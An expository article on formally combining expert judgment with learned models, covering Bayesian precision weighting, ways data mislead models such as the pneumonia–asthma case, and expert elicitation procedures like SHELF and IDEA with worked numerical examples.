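# Formally combining expert judgment with learned models when data mislead

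## Expert judgment, learned models and how the two are combined

A woman arrives at an emergency room with stomach bleeding. A risk score computed from nine items in her record is low enough to send her home, but her daughter has told the doctor about two earlier bleeds that no hospital recorded, and the doctor wants to keep her overnight.

Formal methods for combining expert judgment with learned models handle such disagreements with a fixed procedure. The doctor states a belief in a form that a computation can use, and a rule determines how far that belief moves the result. The idea is older than modern machine learning. Weather forecasters have merged theory with measurements since the 1950s, according to *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey of such methods by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019). *Prior knowledge elicitation*, by Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), traces the practice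 of asking experts for probability distributions to the 1960s. It also finds that few people who build statistical models do this, partly because they lack software that fits into ordinary modelling work and partly because there are few convincing success stories.

### Learned models, policies and rewards

A learned model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to examples. The analyst chooses a family of candidate functions and supplies training data, a table of past cases in which each row pairs inputs (age, blood pressure, haemoglobin) with an outcome (whether the patient needed a transfusion). The algorithm searches the family for the function whose predictions come closest to the recorded outcomes, and this function is then used to predict outcomes for new patients. The algorithm can pick up patterns that come from the hospital's record-keeping as well as patterns that come from the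 disease, because both reduce the prediction error and the procedure does not distinguish between them.

A learned policy is a function, fitted from data or by trial, that chooses an action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random. Over many rounds, training keeps whatever brings more reward, and the policy may become a rule such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

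For a thermostat, a programmer can write the reward in one line. Nobody can do that for the quality of an answer to a frightened patient. Developers therefore train a reward model (or value model), a learned function that scores how good an output or outcome is. The usual raw material is comparisons: people see two answers, a and b, to the same question and pick the better one. The standard statistical model for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the picks to the scores r(a) and r(b):

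probability that people prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A one-point lead in a reward model's score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither probability, because only the difference matters. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. An error in the proxy becomes an error in the policy because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well.

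### What makes someone an expert

An expert here is someone who knows something relevant that the training data do not contain. This may be a fact about the case at hand, like the daughter's story, or a mechanism. For example, von Rueden and colleagues mention the cancer surgeon's experience that the number of lymph nodes with metastases rises with the size of the tumour. An analyst can write this relationship as an inequality.

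An expert can know something the model does not and still predict worse than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small constructed example. The outcome is the sum of a quantity X that the model and the expert both see, a quantity U that only the expert sees, and some noise. The model estimates the contribution of X precisely. The expert registers only whether X and U are positive or negative, and is somewhat inconsistent. For some natural distributions of these quantities, the model's error is clearly smaller, even after an analyst rescales the expert's guesses. Yet the guesses still contain information about the sign of U, which no model trained on X alone can recover.

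The same paper turns this into a test. The analyst pairs patients whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly identical, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions within each pair, and repeats the shuffle many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the doctors were probably using information outside the record. Alur and colleagues ran the test on emergency-room decisions about gastrointestinal bleeding, comparing the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score with nine inputs. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but their decisions still contained information that the score lacked.

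In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, the same group (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 2,893 such patients. They sorted the patients into 669 groups with identical values on all nine inputs, but most groups had only a handful of people, too few to determine where a doctor's opinion helps. When they grouped patients by score instead, the decision to admit still predicted adverse events at most score levels, including those just above and below the usual threshold for admission. This result calls for some caution because a hospital watches admitted patients more closely, and its records may miss adverse events in those it sends home.

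The 2023 test would also miss an expert whose only advantage is a better understanding of the mechanism. A doctor who reads the same nine inputs with a better theory of the disease adds nothing beyond X, by the test's definition. But that doctor may still be right where the model is wrong once the patients or treatments change.

### Bayes' rule and precision weighting

To enter a calculation, an expert's knowledge needs a mathematical form. The most developed one is the prior, a probability distribution that states what someone believes about a quantity before using the data at hand. Mikkola and colleagues define elicitation as the structured process of getting such a distribution out of an expert. The likelihood gives, for each possible value of the quantity, how probable the observed data would be if that value were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. With θ for the unknown quantity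 and y for the data,

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The left side is the posterior, which is the prior updated with the data. The denominator p(y) only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, a surgeon might expect patients to stay in a clinic for an average of 10 days after a certain operation, with a standard deviation of 2 days for the uncertainty in that estimate. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the surgeon believes there is about a 95% chance that the true average is between 6 and 14 days. The clinic's records cover 25 patients, whose stays average 16 days with a standard deviation of 5 days. The standard error of that average, which is its typical distance from the true average due to random sampling, is 5/√25 = 1 day.

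For normal distributions Bayes' rule reduces to simple arithmetic, which Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive for observations of known variance. Write m and τ for the expert's estimate and standard deviation, and x and s for the data's estimate and standard error:

posterior mean = (m/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Statisticians call the inverse of a variance the precision. The surgeon's estimate has a precision of 1/4 = 0.25 and the data have a precision of 1/1 = 1, so the estimate gets 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the weight and the data get 80%. The posterior mean is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 16 = 14.8 days. The posterior variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89 days.

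Whoever uses this formula accepts both stated uncertainties as correct. The table keeps the estimates at 10 and 16 and changes only the uncertainties.

| Expert's standard deviation | Standard error of the data | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14.8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | 15.6 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 3 | 11.8 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.10 |

If the surgeon was overconfident and should have given an uncertainty of 4, the answer moves towards the data. If the records are less reliable than they look and their error is closer to 3, the answer falls by three days. The last row shows the result with 2,500 patients, where the surgeon's opinion has almost no effect. This is appropriate when the records are sound, but a standard error covers only random sampling error. If the clinic's database leaves out everyone who went home within a week, more patients bring the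 estimate closer to a wrong number, while the uncertainty calculated by the formula shrinks.

The variance formula also contains neither m nor x, so the posterior spread is the same whether the expert and the data agree perfectly or the expert says 10 days and the data average 16. A six-day gap should make an analyst wonder whether one of the two is off, but it doesn't increase the stated uncertainty.

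### Calibration and accuracy

The weights come from the stated uncertainties of people and models, so it matters whether these are honest and accurate. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% probability, about 90% of them happen. If the surgeon were calibrated, the truth would fall inside the stated 95% range about 95% of the time over many such questions.

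Accuracy is separate from calibration. Suppose one in five patients on a ward will have a second bleed. A doctor who gives every patient a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which patients will bleed again. A second doctor gives a 60% risk to each patient who will bleed again and 40% to each who will not. A 50% threshold then classifies every patient correctly, but the second doctor is badly calibrated because the actual rates in the two groups are 100% and 0%.

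An analyst can often correct the colleague's probabilities by relabelling them, given enough past cases to see how often events rated at "60%" happened, but relabelling doesn't help the first doctor. Precision weighting, however, is most vulnerable to a poorly calibrated source. An expert who is often wrong but admits it by giving a wide distribution gets little weight and does little damage to the combined estimate.

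### Where expert knowledge can enter

Von Rueden and colleagues sort the ways expert knowledge can enter machine learning by stage: the training data, the family of candidate functions, the learning algorithm and the finished model's output. Sorting them by what the knowledge affects is more useful for deciding which prevails when expert and data disagree. The knowledge can affect a belief about a quantity, the shape of the model, the choice of actions, the definition of a good result, or a single case.

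A prior expresses an expert's beliefs about quantities, weighted by how unsure the expert is. A constraint on the model is a blunter way to use expert judgment. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. They trained models on up to 68,345 patients and tested them on the other 17,087. Predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer stage got worse. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion with one clinical collaborator, chose nine features, including age and tumour stage, that should only lower predicted survival as they increase. They then retrained with that rule built in. The models with and without the rule performed equally well. Given one patient who survived and one who died, each model gave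 the survivor the higher chance of survival in about 77 of 100 pairs. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model did better. All the test patients came from the same database, so the equal performance shows that the rule did not worsen predictions there, but does not establish that the clinicians were right.

A constraint of this kind has no standard deviation attached. If the clinicians are mistaken about a feature, no amount of data will correct the model on that point. Softer versions exist. Von Rueden and colleagues describe adding a term to the error that the algorithm minimizes, so that each violation of the expert's rule costs something:

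total error = λ₁ × (misfit to the data) + λ₂ × (complexity of the model) + λ₃ × (violation of the expert's rule)

A large λ₃ acts almost like a hard constraint, while with a small one the data dominate. Someone has to choose λ₃, and unlike the weight in Bayes' rule, it does not follow from the expert's stated uncertainty.

An expert can forbid a learned policy from taking certain actions, or supply a reference policy and have training penalize departures from it. Lambert describes this penalty as the most common way to keep a language model close to its starting point while training raises its reward. Experts can also influence every later decision, without seeing any of them, by putting their knowledge into the reward. They do this by making the comparisons used to train a reward model or by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer.

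The last place expert judgment can enter is the single decision, when the doctor in the emergency room looks at the score and overrides it. Only an override can use the daughter's story, since no prior or constraint written in advance could have anticipated it. Overrides also let the model influence the expert, who sees the score before deciding. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a decision maker who follows Bayes' rule and treats a model's prediction as evidence about the world. It shows that what this person learns can make the model's help harmful even under near-ideal conditions.

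All five routes face two risks. The data may mislead, as the clinic's database did by omitting short stays, and the expert may be biased. Alur and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that simple statistical formulas have often beaten expert forecasters in studies going back to 1954. Their earlier paper cites a finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Experts who state priors are prone to overconfidence and to anchoring, which means staying too close to the number they started from, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026). In the precision formula, giving the expert more weight gives the data less, so reducing one risk increases the other. To improve on this trade-off, an analyst needs outside evidence about which source is wrong, such as the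 expert's record on questions with known answers or an account of how the clinic came to record some patients and miss others.

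## How data mislead a model, and when an expert could know better

An estimate computed from data can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise comes from chance in which cases landed in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias comes from how the data arose, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

American surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in 2021 offer a rare measurement of both, because official counts of administered doses supplied a benchmark. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points in May. An online panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points at that time, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The error of a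 simple survey average splits exactly into three factors:

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents, σ the standard deviation of the answer in the population, and r the correlation between responding and being vaccinated. The Facebook survey reached about one adult in a thousand, which makes the square root about 32. With σ close to 0.5, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. Random sampling keeps r near zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to answer. In April the survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

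### Where bias comes from

One way data can mislead a model is through confounding, where a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built from more than 400,000 patient records. For one woman who smokes, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. A doctor who read this difference as the effect of the drug would take her off it. More likely, earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk.

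Adding variables to correct a model can introduce new errors. A British model of Covid-19 deaths, fitted to data on more than 17 million adults, estimated a lower risk for current smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it probably attributed part of the harm of smoking to those diseases. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking protects people, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding measures.

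Treatment can also affect the outcomes a model learns from. British doctors use QRISK3, which predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, to decide who should start on statins. Its developers did not account for statins that patients began taking during those ten years. A person may therefore get a low score because similar patients in the past soon started statins, and the score doesn't show what that person's risk would be without them.

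In other cases the outcome is missing for everyone whom an earlier decision excluded. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. In medicine, a review of 58 studies on predicting outcomes for patients on heart-lung machines found that all of them used only patients who had received the treatment, even though 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

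Distribution shift makes a once accurate model wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the term "zombie predictions" for court risk scores that don't account for recent reforms. If a county starts offering services that reduce rearrests among released defendants, a score fitted to older records keeps predicting the old rate.

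A model can be trained to predict a proxy instead of the real target. Many American health systems reserve extra care for the patients with the greatest medical need, but widely used tools rank patients by predicted cost, because billing records contain costs. A sick person who rarely gets to see a doctor has low costs, so the tools rank that person low.

Finally, the inputs may be wrong. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues found that 91% of 14,199 pneumonia patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero for every rate they considered normal, and the records contained no values between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 75, the model would have no training cases with that value.

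### The pneumonia case

Those records came from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. About 11% of the patients in the records died. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On another of the project's datasets, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the networks assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time. The figure was 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature.

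One of the competing methods, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

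Some invented numbers show the size such a bias can reach. Suppose 95% of asthmatics got intensive care and 5% of them died, while 30% died among the few who stayed at home. The recorded death rate is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

This is well below the 11% for all patients, and more records won't stop a model from reproducing it. The admission decision depends on the 30%. If every asthmatic had gone to intensive care, the records would contain no information about that number. Liu and colleagues say that estimating the effect of a decision from past data requires, among other conditions, that every kind of person had some chance of receiving either option. Where this condition fails, the knowledge has to come from outside the data, for instance from a lung specialist who understands how pneumonia affects asthmatic airways.

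The project team rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. They could have repaired the asthma pattern, for example by removing that feature, but they worried that nobody could read the networks to look for others like it. Pregnant women, for instance, might also look safe because they receive aggressive treatment. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that experts can read and edit to the same kind of records. It again gave asthmatics a lower risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

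The unedited model could still serve an insurer. Caruana calls it correct for actuarial use in the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic customers will die under the care they will actually receive, and hospitals will keep sending them to intensive care. However, the model's forecasts would fail if hospitals began to use it for admissions.

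### Why held-out data did not reveal the problem

Analysts usually check a model on held-out data, which are cases they set aside before training. The 2015 study trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care, and most had survived. A model therefore scores better on the test if it predicts a low risk for them than if it predicts the true risk they would face at home.

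Testing a model on data from other hospitals can reveal some failures. External tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. But other hospitals also treat asthmatics intensively, so an external test would probably have confirmed the asthma rule.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows with a constructed example that even accuracy after deployment can be misleading. A cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, so it treats only those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,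 so these patients now die sooner than before, and the model becomes even better at separating short from long survivors.

The same paper proves, for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it can stay well calibrated only if using it leaves outcomes unchanged.

A trial that randomly assigns some hospitals to use the model would measure the harm directly, and van Geloven and colleagues recommend such trials as the final check. In the pneumonia case, such a trial would have required sending asthmatics home and counting the deaths among them.

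### When the expert alone beats the data alone

A simple inequality shows how much bias it takes before an expert does better than the data. Let θ be the true value of a quantity, such as the average recovery time after an operation, and let e be the expert's error. The data consist of n cases with variance σ² between them and a bias of b. The average of the data, x̄, misses the truth by

x̄ − θ = b + noise

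The noise averages zero over repeated samples and has variance σ²/n. Squaring both sides gives b², the squared noise and a cross term, and the cross term averages out to zero. So

expected squared error of the data = b² + σ²/n

and the expert alone beats the data alone when

e² < b² + σ²/n

Suppose the expert is off by 0.3 days, so that e² = 0.09, and recovery times have a variance of 4. With unbiased data, the expert is more accurate as long as 4/n is greater than 0.09, or up to 44 cases. With a bias of 0.5 days, b² alone is 0.25, so the expert is more accurate at any sample size.

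| Bias of the data | Squared error, 10 cases | Squared error, 100 cases | Squared error, 10,000 cases | Expert wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | up to 44 cases |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.0404 | up to 79 cases |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.2504 | always |

The inequality applies only to choosing one source over the other. If the sources' errors are unrelated, a weighted combination can be more accurate than either, provided the analyst has some idea of how large b is.

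### What can stand in for the unknown errors

In practice nobody knows e or b. An analyst who knew the bias would simply subtract it.

The best substitute for knowing b is a specific explanation of how the data came to mislead. Unlike a general objection that something looks wrong, the explanation that asthmatics went straight to intensive care identifies the direction of the bias, the patients it affects and the decision for which it matters.

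The expert's belief should also have a source other than the suspect data. A doctor who has long watched asthmatics recover in the same intensive care units may have concluded that they cope well with pneumonia. That belief would repeat the model's error, so agreement between the doctor and the model would not be evidence that either is right. Knowledge of how asthma affects breathing, or experience in a place without intensive care, is more independent of the data.

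A track record on questions with known answers helps to estimate e, but the answers must not come from the process suspected of producing misleading data. A doctor who rated asthmatics as high-risk would look like a poor forecaster when judged against the pneumonia records. The shuffling test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency-room doctors has the same weakness, since it compares the doctors' decisions with recorded outcomes.

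Unequal costs of error can settle a case in which the evidence is thin. Let q be the probability that the expert is right about the pattern. Following the expert has the lower expected cost when

q × (cost of wrongly trusting the data) > (1 − q) × (cost of wrongly trusting the expert)

If sending an asthmatic home by mistake is 20 times as bad as a needless admission, the expert should prevail whenever q exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Needless admissions also do harm, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems and low-risk pneumonia patients are safer at home. Still, a threshold this low lets a faint suspicion override the data, even though people can form faint suspicions about anything.

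### Guarding against invented mechanisms

A clever expert can think up a plausible mechanism for any unwelcome pattern. In the pneumonia study, for example, the model's risk curve drops above the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on very few patients, but they also mention a rare genetic type that ages well. The curve also jumps at 86, and they suggest that doctors may treat people over 85 differently or that the jump is an artefact of the model. They present all of these explanations as guesses, and they want further investigation before anyone removes the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

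Experts can also be worse than the data on details. Medical experts on the original project had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues gave their model these ranges instead of the raw numbers, it ranked about one fewer pair in 100 correctly.

An expert's explanation deserves more weight if it has other implications that an analyst can check. If intensive care explains why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, admission records should show that they entered intensive care sooner than other patients with equally severe pneumonia. Their survival advantage should also be smaller in hospitals with few intensive care beds. If both checks fail, the expert's explanation should not override the model.

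It also helps if experts write down whether they expect each feature to raise or lower the prediction before they see what the model learned. An analyst could also mix some deliberately reversed patterns in with the real ones. If clinicians explain the reversed patterns as fluently as the real ones, their explanations provide little information. Caruana recommends comparing the model's graphs with graphs from other years and other datasets. This exposes overfitting and local coding habits, but not a treatment practice common to all the hospitals.

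### Expert feedback on causes, tested under shift

If experts know about causes and models know about correlations, the experts' contribution should grow as new cases become less like the training data. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, tested this in meta-learning, where a model trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. In their medical application, each task is to predict one disease. The usual approach starts every new task from the same prior, which can do more harm than good if the new disease works differently from the old ones. Their method shifts the prior according to the disease's causal mechanism:

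prior mean for the new task = shared mean + W × z

Here z is a short list of numbers that summarizes the mechanism, and W is a learned matrix that converts z into changes in the model's parameters. Without seeing any data, the expert helps find z for the new disease by answering questions of the form "Is it more like disease A or disease B?" The algorithm picks the most informative questions and allows for some wrong answers.

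In simulated tasks with ten features, four features caused the outcome. Another was only correlated with the outcome, and this correlation weakened as the new task moved further from the old ones. Summaries based on correlations gave the best predictions at the smallest shift, where the non-causal feature was still informative. As the shift grew, predictions from these summaries and from the shared prior got worse, while those from causal summaries held up. This comparison used the correct z, which assumes a perfect expert and a perfect causal analysis.

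Mäkinen and colleagues also prove a condition under which the causal prior does at least as well as the shared one:

expert's error + error of the causal analysis ≤ C × size of the shift

C is a constant, and the proof assumes that z exactly determines the best parameters for the task. The condition resembles the expert-or-data inequality, with the size of the shift in place of the data's bias. When the shift is small, even a good expert may be too inaccurate to help.

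A second simulation replaced the perfect expert with a program that gave partly random answers; none of the experiments used human experts. Predictions stayed close to those made with the correct z at every level of shift, but deep kernel transfer, a standard method that used no expert, also did well throughout.

The last test used the health records of 220,571 people in the UK Biobank, with nine diseases for training and four for testing. Answers from a simulated expert improved predictions for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the two furthest from the training diseases, when the summaries came from one of the two causal methods. The answers worsened predictions for heart attacks. A model trained on that task alone ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly, while the three expert-guided versions, two causal and one based on correlations, ranked between 67.7% and 69.3% correctly. With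 summaries taken directly from a larger dataset, those three versions ranked between 70.5% and 71.4% correctly, which suggests that much of the loss came from reconstructing z from the expert's answers.

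## Turning an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution

In those simulations, a program gave the expert's answers in the form the algorithm needed, but a human expert may not have answers in that form. A lung specialist may know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous without having thought about a probability distribution for the death rate of asthmatics treated at home. Elicitation is the process of building that distribution by asking the expert a series of questions, whose wording and order can change the result.

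### The Sheffield procedure

A widely used procedure comes with SHELF, a package of templates, instructions and software that the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a workshop for the British health department in 2014. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, judged how common long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035.

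The first step is to define the quantity so precisely that all the experts understand it the same way. The planners wanted the total number of conditions, which depends on the size of the age group in 2035, the rate of conditions per thousand people in 2012 and the percentage change in that rate. Good data existed for the first two, so the experts had to judge only the change.

Next, the facilitator, who runs the session, briefs the experts with a dossier of the relevant evidence, to which they can contribute beforehand. The experts also practise on a question with nothing at stake. In *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*, doctors preparing for a trial in a rare childhood disease guessed the proportion of black blocks in a jar of 60 pink and black ones.

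The experts then write down their judgments privately. Each gives a lower and an upper bound for the plausible values. To test these bounds, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range. Each expert next gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. Finally, the expert splits each half at a quartile, so that the truth is equally likely to lie in any of the four resulting intervals.

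The software fits a distribution to each expert's answers, and the facilitator shows all of them to the group. The experts explain their differences by referring to the dossier. They then judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion, so they don't have to agree on a personal belief. For this round the facilitator can name three values and ask for the probability that the truth lies above or below each, which keeps the experts from just negotiating over their medians.

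In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%, although only one expert had privately given it less than 0.25. O'Hagan says the group had reasons for this but regrets that the written record omits them. When a group becomes more certain than its members' first answers suggest, the facilitator has to find out whether the members learned something from each other or just wanted to agree.

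In the last step, the facilitator fits a distribution to the group's answers and shows the experts what it implies. In one case, the experts rejected the first curve because it was symmetric and their judgments were not. The second gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%, but they accepted it because they considered such a fall unlikely enough to ignore. A zero like this would need more care in a prior, because under Bayes' rule a value with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data.

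### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, the experts usually don't meet. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. After two or more rounds, a formula pools their final distributions. This prevents a senior colleague from dominating the others, but it also makes misunderstandings harder to notice. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi study with full probability distributions failed because the experts had not read the emailed instructions or had not fully understood them.

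IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe it as a Delphi procedure with two private rounds and a guided discussion in between. The discussion serves to share evidence and clear up ambiguous questions, and the experts need not reach a consensus. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Analysts then adjust the ranges to a common level, such as 80%:

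adjusted lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lower bound) × 80 / stated confidence in %

If an expert's best guess is 10 and the lower bound is 6, with 60% confidence, the lower bound adjusted to 80% confidence is 10 − 4 × 80/60 ≈ 4.7. The same rule adjusts the upper bound. This is convenient for comparing experts, but it doesn't produce a full distribution. The standard questions also don't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value.

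Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef and could later check 13 of them. Seventy-six people answered by email in eight groups. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' answers. Discussion made answers more accurate and removed some large errors. For example, one participant had put the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef at 60 per survey tow but corrected this to 0.6, and divers later measured 0.14.

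The procedures differ on when experts should see the evidence. SHELF shows it to them at the start so that they don't overlook anything. The IDEA guide recommends holding back most background information until after the first round, because experts may stay too close to the numbers in it. O'Hagan, who has a stake in SHELF, says that nobody can yet tell which procedure is best. No one has run a proper test, which would assign many real experts at random to different procedures and wait for the true values.

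### From three answers to a beta distribution

The pneumonia records couldn't show how many asthmatics would die without intensive care. Suppose a specialist gives a median of 30% for this death rate and a 90% range from 10% to 55%, with a 5% chance on each side of the range.

A common choice for proportions is the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b:

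p(θ) ∝ θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), with mean a / (a + b)

The software looks for the values of a and b that bring the distribution's 5%, 50% and 95% points closest to the specialist's answers. With three answers and only two parameters, the match is rarely exact.

| | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's answers | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Beta(2, 5) | 6% | 26% | 58% |
| Beta(3, 7) | 10% | 29% | 55% |
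| Beta(6, 14) | 15% | 29% | 48% |

Beta(3, 7) fits best among pairs of whole numbers. Its parameters are easy to interpret because of how the distribution changes with data. If k of n patients die, the posterior is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Each death adds 1 to a and each survival adds 1 to b. The specialist's prior therefore has the same weight as ten imaginary patients, of whom three died. If 20 real asthmatics stayed at home and two of them died, the posterior would be Beta(5, 25), with a mean of 5/30, or about 17%.

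The fitted curve implies probabilities that the specialist never stated. Beta(3, 7) gives about a 7% chance that the death rate is below 11%, the rate for all patients in the pneumonia records. A specialist who considers it almost impossible that asthma makes pneumonia safer should revise the answers. Narrowing the range to 15–48% gives Beta(6, 14), which lowers that chance to about 1%. It also doubles the prior's weight to 20 imaginary patients, and the specialist should know this before agreeing.

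Fifteen experts went through a similar exercise for MYPAN, a trial of two drugs for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels in children. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* reports their prior for the remission rate on the standard drug as Beta(3.6, 2.1), with a mean of 63% and a 90% range from 30% to 91%. This prior holds about as much information as data from five patients. The experts were much surer about how the two drugs compared, and that part of their prior was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug. This is a strong claim for such a rare disease, and it is easier to challenge when expressed as a number of patients than as a standard deviation.

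### Asking about parameters or outcomes

Doctors are easy to ask about a death rate because they can picture the patients, but other parameters are harder to ask about. In a logistic regression, the weight for asthma is a change in the logarithm of the odds of death. Few doctors have an opinion about that number, but many could say how many deaths they would expect among 100 patients with asthma and among 100 without it. Mikkola and colleagues note that in fields like social science, parameters often have meaning only within their model.

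An analyst can ask an expert about a model's parameters, which is called structural elicitation, or about observable outcomes, which is called predictive elicitation. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes predictive elicitation as more complex and time-consuming, since the analyst has to work backwards from the expert's answers to a prior on the parameters.

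Several priors can lead to the same predictions. Suppose a surgeon expects the next patient to stay in the clinic for 10 days, with a standard deviation of 5 days. This uncertainty combines two things, the surgeon's doubt about the true average (τ) and the variation between patients (σ). If both are normal,

τ² + σ² = 5² = 25

A τ of 3 and a σ of 4 satisfy this equation, and so do a τ of 4 and a σ of 3. The surgeon's answer is consistent with both pairs, but new data will change the estimated average more with the second. If the next patient stays for 16 days, the estimate rises to 12.2 days with the first pair and to 13.8 with the second. To find out which pair fits the surgeon's beliefs, the analyst could ask about the average stay of the next 100 patients. The variation between patients almost cancels out in that average, so the surgeon's standard deviation for it should be about 3 days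 with the first pair and 4 with the second.

### Searching for a prior by simulation

For models with many parameters, nobody can solve such equations by hand. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present an open-source Python package that searches for a suitable prior by simulation. The analyst specifies the model, the general form of the prior and the questions for the expert. The program starts with some values λ for the prior's settings, such as its means and standard deviations. It draws parameters from this prior, simulates outcomes from them and computes the same summaries that the expert gave, for example the quartiles of the length of stay. It then measures the total mismatch:

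L(λ) = Σ wₘ × Dₘ(simulated summary m, expert's summary m)

D measures the distance between the simulated and the stated summary, and the analyst chooses the weights w. The program changes λ slightly to reduce L and simulates again, often for hundreds of rounds. The expert can answer questions about parameters, outcomes or derived quantities, such as the share of outcome variation the model explains. The prior can be a standard distribution, or a neural network can learn its shape.

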